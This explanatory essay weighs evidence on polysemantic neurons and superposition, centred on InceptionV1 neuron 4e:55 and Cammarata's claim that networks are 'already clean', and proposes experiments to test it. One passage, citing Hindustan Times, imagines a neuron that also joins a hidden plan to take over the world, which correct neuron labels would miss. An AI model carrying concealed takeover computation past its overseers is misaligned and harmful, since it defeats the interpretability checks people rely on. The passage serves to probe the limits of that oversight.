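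The tuning curves are good evidence that combinations of neurons carry information about the missing orientations. It is less clear that the network uses these combinations as separate features. Suppose two neighbouring curve detectors have activations of 10 and 1 at the orientation one of them prefers, which sum to 11, and 7 and 7 halfway between their preferred orientations, which sum to 14. Adding their activations then gives a "detector" for the halfway orientation, whether or not the network uses it. A later neuron that used this sum would be better evidence of a separate feature than the tuning curves are.

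It is also unclear how many curve detectors a network should have, because orientation is continuous and a network could represent it as a position on a ring instead of a list of separate features. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* (2026) cites several recent studies that found such shapes in image models. In some of these models, colours lie on smooth surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness, and activations reflect how objects are arranged in space. A sparse autoencoder has to divide a smooth surface into pieces. The number of pieces probably depends on how many directions the researcher gives it, so whether detectors seem to be "missing" may depend partly on that choice.

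For deeper layers and newer models, the evidence that directions are better units than neurons is mixed. People's ratings of vision transformers favoured directions, but Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic scores did not.

Goodfire, the company where Cammarata now works, also lists a 2025 paper by Gorton and Lewis that makes a much larger claim for superposition in its title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In the example of three directions in a plane, adding a little "car" to a picture of a cat lowers the cat reading because the two directions overlap. With hundreds of overlapping features, many changes too small to notice could add up to a wrong answer. This would fit the finding that optimized images are more useful for a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples, although that finding has other possible explanations.

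### Plausible features from random weights

Sparse autoencoders may find interpretable directions even in a network that has learned nothing. When researchers trained them on transformer language models with random weights, they often couldn't use the usual summary scores to tell the results from those for trained models. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar problem with some attribution maps in 2018.

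One suggested explanation is that the input consists of many sparse features, which random layers largely preserve. Another is that the random layers create the sparse structure. The first seems quite plausible for images. A patch of blue sky differs from a patch of grass before any network has processed it, and random filters would give the two patches different activations. An autoencoder could then find a "sky" direction in a network that can't recognize anything. The untrained ResNet that scored above chance in Zimmermann and colleagues' test is a similar case.

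Some directions in trained networks clearly come from learning. For example, a direction for curves at a missing orientation is unlikely to come from random weights if it ignores colour and brightness. But a researcher who reports that 80% of an autoencoder's directions are interpretable should also report the figure for an untrained copy of the network. If that figure is 60%, learning accounts for much less than the full 80%.

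### A V shape instead of cats and cars

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the Circuits project and co-authored the 2020 article, helped make 4e:55 famous. On 15 October 2026, he published a different explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that the field misread its main examples of polysemantic neurons.

He describes opening the grid of images for 4e:55, which he had seen hundreds of times, and thinking for a few seconds about what single thing it might show. His answer was "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron" (quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*). A cat's pointed face forms a V, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

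According to HeadTopics' news article *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* also reports responses to V-shaped flames and fox faces. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it. The optimized images that Olah and colleagues published in 2017 had already shown foxes next to the cats and cars.

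These examples make an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars look much less likely, because such a mixture would give no reason to expect a pool table. But the V shape leaves some things unexplained. A dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so one could easily have listed it among the pointed things if the neuron had responded to it. The cat legs from 2020 are also hard to explain. Two legs can form a narrow V, but then the neuron should respond just as strongly to the legs of a dog or a table.

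HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. This claim is weaker than "it's not a cat and car neuron" and easier to reconcile with the optimized images, which contain whiskers and fur that a pure V detector wouldn't need.

### Pose neurons, and the car among the dogs

Cammarata reports that 4e:55 is one of more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose, meaning a shape or orientation that cars, dogs and other objects can share. To his knowledge, nobody had noticed them. He blames this partly on the habit of describing neurons by listing objects. When he gets stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it if he couldn't use groups of nouns. Most of the concepts in Network Dissection's list are also nouns, and none would fit "narrow end pointing down".

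Pose neurons are also relevant to the circuit that introduced superposition in 2020, in which the car detector in layer 4c feeds into dog neurons in 4d. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car feature in those dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron uses that combination and that the connection is ordinary generalization and composition. For instance, a neuron that represents which way an animal or vehicle is facing would need input from both dog and car detectors, so a strong weight from the car detector wouldn't show that the network was storing the car feature for later recovery.

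The old account has a serious problem because no later neuron is known to read the code. In the example with four neurons, the code is useless unless some later neuron computes A + C − B − D. It is hard to prove that no such neuron exists, because the information could be recovered gradually over several layers. Cammarata also says he knows of no second published circuit with the right form, so what many people took for a general principle rested on one example in vision.

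### How a neuron grows

Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as recursive generalization. As a neuron learns, it adds things similar to what it already detects, then things similar to those. In his clearest example, a neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated meanings and miss the two small steps that connected them during training.

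He credits the idea to a little-noticed part of the 2021 article he co-wrote on CLIP's multimodal neurons. He hadn't yet watched neurons change during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find. The deep layers again came out messy, but he reports that these neurons spread into "reasonable, adjacent territory" rather than picking up unrelated things.

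Superposition predicts that a neuron will combine things that rarely occur together, whatever they look like, while recursive generalization predicts that it will combine things the network represents similarly. The difference may matter little for predicting the trained neuron's responses, because a description of the neuron still has to mention both "iy" and "do it yourself".

Researchers who look for a path between any two things may also find one. A cat resembles a fox, a fox's fur resembles a flame, and a flame resembles a tulip. They can check the path against records of the neuron at different stages of training, because the steps have to occur in that order. If the neuron detected cats and tulips before it detected foxes or flames, the explanation would be wrong.

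### What went wrong in the late layers

Cammarata agrees with the 2017 appendix that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but he claims that superposition was not the cause. He lists several reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic: the tools or the explanations made with them may be poor, the network may have learned badly, the neuron may have grown offshoots, or there may be real superposition. For InceptionV1, he blames a design that made the later layers "overflow" and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was.

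To support this, he trained new versions with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He kept the size of the network and the training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, and calls this the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands. Anyone can browse the network online.

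Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smallest networks represent broader categories. For example, a small network might have a single neuron for cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated things to share one, the smallest networks should instead have had the worst mixtures.

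This is the most important evidence in the essay for vision networks because it concerns whole layers rather than one famous neuron. The new network had the same number of neurons and learned from the same photographs, so the pressure to share neurons should have been about the same. But the new design may have relieved that pressure in another way, for example by giving the network somewhere else to hold information. Clear neurons in the new network also don't show what the neurons in the old one do.

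The result also seems to conflict with Zimmermann and colleagues' measurements, in which no newer network did better than InceptionV1, but the two may be compatible. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons from many layers and measured how well a few extreme photographs predict others, while Cammarata judged whether he could understand a neuron, and his most striking figure is for the last layer only. Running Zimmermann and colleagues' scoring program on the original and improved versions of InceptionV1, layer by layer, would show whether the improvement is as large as Cammarata's judgment suggests.

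### The language-model figures

Most of the publicity concerned language models. Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is a pole. A neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes rather than one polysemantic neuron. Hindustan Times adds that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from an older model, GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7% in his 2023 project. thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

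### How loose is "one main job"?

Some readers treated the essay as a historic event. Others, including several interpretability researchers, thought it was merely fine, according to a comment that thezvi quotes. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, grants that Cammarata "may well not be right". Steven Boykey Sidley of Rhodes University stressed that the findings had not been peer-reviewed, according to HeadTopics.

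Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised the most important objection to 4e:55. He thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The standard matters because a broad enough description fits almost any ten photographs. "Things with a pointed part" covers cats, cars, pool tables, stars, leaves, knives and most birds. If the neuron responds to only a few of these, the description is a poor way to predict its responses, even though it fits everything that activates the neuron.

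Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations, how deep the layer is and what one counts as one thing. He says he kept a rough figure in the essay mainly because early readers felt lost without it. One of his examples is a language-model neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. He thinks the reason these things share a neuron matters more than whether they count as one meaning or three. If the network groups them because it treats them as similar, researchers can study the neuron as it is, with its few related meanings. They would have to train a second network to separate the meanings only if the grouping were arbitrary.

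This is a reasonable reply, but it answers a different question. Someone who opens the page for 4e:55 wants to know what the neuron's activation on a given photograph means. If the answer is "a cat's face, a car or perhaps a pool table", a good reason for grouping those things doesn't make the answer less ambiguous. Nanda and Cammarata could agree on how 4e:55 responds to every image and still disagree about whether it has one meaning.

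The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, was published on 10 November 2026 and is more cautious than the essay. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied the neurons of another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and grouped each neuron's strong activations by the computation they are part of. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. But they don't claim that every neuron means one thing, and they describe some as "genuinely polysemantic". The paper contains no new evidence about InceptionV1, so the account of 4e:55 still rests on the essay.

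### Knowing the neurons without knowing the network

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a researcher would still have to work out how neurons act together. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. The newspaper's example is a neuron for pointed objects that is also part of a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is active. A researcher could correctly label the two neurons "pointed" and "socks" and still not know about the plan.

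In InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, for example, someone could correctly label the left-facing and right-facing detectors without noticing that they inhibit each other. This inhibition keeps the network from detecting a dog head in a jumble of snouts and fur.

This is harder in large models because more neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons each of 23 language models needs for a given piece of text to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In one family of models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so the number of pairs of neurons rose about 400-fold.

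Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a jigsaw or crossword, where each piece or word limits what can fit around it. Larger models also have more specialized neurons, which are easier to recognize. He suggests that it may be easier to understand a whole network than only the part one cares about. The Circuits project offers some support, since the wheel and window detectors helped explain the car detector. But the project also spent months on ten curve detectors and left many small weights unexplained.

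Another compromise is that superposition exists, but not in neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in a transformer's residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream has to carry the results of many layers, so it needs compression more, and she argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, but its small intermediate layers, which squeeze hundreds of channels into a few, may be a more likely place to find superposition than 4e:55, although her argument concerns only transformers.

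### How to tell a shared shape from an arbitrary mixture

The pool table and bullet train examples came from looking at what activates 4e:55 and then describing it. A better test fixes the description first and uses it to make predictions that could fail. Researchers tested curve detectors this way with drawings, and V shapes are just as easy to draw. The table gives the activation each account predicts for 4e:55.

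| Picture | If it detects a V shape | If it is an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat's face | High | High |
| The same face with its fur and eyes but a round outline | Low | High |
| Car front at an angle | High | High |
| The same car with a rounded front | Low | High |
| Plain V drawn on grey | High | Low |
| Plain circle drawn on grey | Low | Low |

If the neuron detects a V, its activation should also fall gradually as someone rounds off the point, widens the angle or turns the V upside down. The result may well lie between the columns' predictions. For example, a plain V and a cat's face with a round outline might each produce half the activation of an ordinary cat's face. The neuron would then respond to a V and also to fur and metal, which is roughly what the October revision suggests.

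A researcher can use the weights to check whether cats and cars activate 4e:55 through the same inputs. As in the study of curve detectors, the researcher would calculate how much each neuron in the previous layer, 4d, contributes to 4e:55, first for a photograph of a cat and then for one of a car. Suppose that contour neurons contribute 6 for each photograph, while whisker neurons add 3 for the cat only and headlight neurons add 3 for the car only. Two thirds of each total then comes from shared inputs, and a shared shape explains most of the response. If the cat's total came entirely from whiskers, eyes and fur and the car's entirely from headlights and metal, there would be no sign of a shared shape. The researcher would also need to check that the contour neurons detect contours, since a shared input could itself respond to both cats and cars.

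One can also look at what the neuron's output is used for. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does this for language models. One neuron in the paper is active on two seemingly unrelated texts, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both, it makes the word "John" more likely, first for a program called John the Ripper and then for the author of the fourth Gospel. The paper found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes different concepts on different occasions. For 4e:55, the equivalent check would be whether later neurons use it in the same way for cats, cars and pool tables, or combine it with other neurons to separate them. Separation alone wouldn't prove superposition, because a network also has to combine "V" with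 "fur" to recognize a cat.

Retrained copies of the network would provide independent evidence. Cammarata points out that a network in superposition could pack its features in many almost equally good ways. If "cat face" could share a neuron with any of 200 features, the chance of finding it with car fronts again in a second copy would be about 1 in 200. If the V shape is the reason, cats and cars should share a neuron repeatedly. A match would be less decisive than these odds suggest, because superposition favours combining features that rarely occur together, so the pairing depends partly on the photographs. Under Dravid and colleagues' model, networks share their clean neurons but mix the remaining features differently, so the test should include many neurons that look mixed, not just the most famous one.

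To answer Nanda's objection, researchers also need to know how often people find a single meaning where there is none. They could combine five of the strongest images from one neuron with five from an unrelated neuron, and mix these artificial sets with real ones. People who don't know which sets are real would write one short description of each, and other people would use it to predict responses to new photographs, including ones that activate the neuron only moderately. If people describe the artificial sets as confidently as the real ones, and the descriptions predict about equally well, then "one main job" is too vague to mean much. If the real neurons do clearly better, Cammarata's claim has support that doesn't depend on his own judgment.
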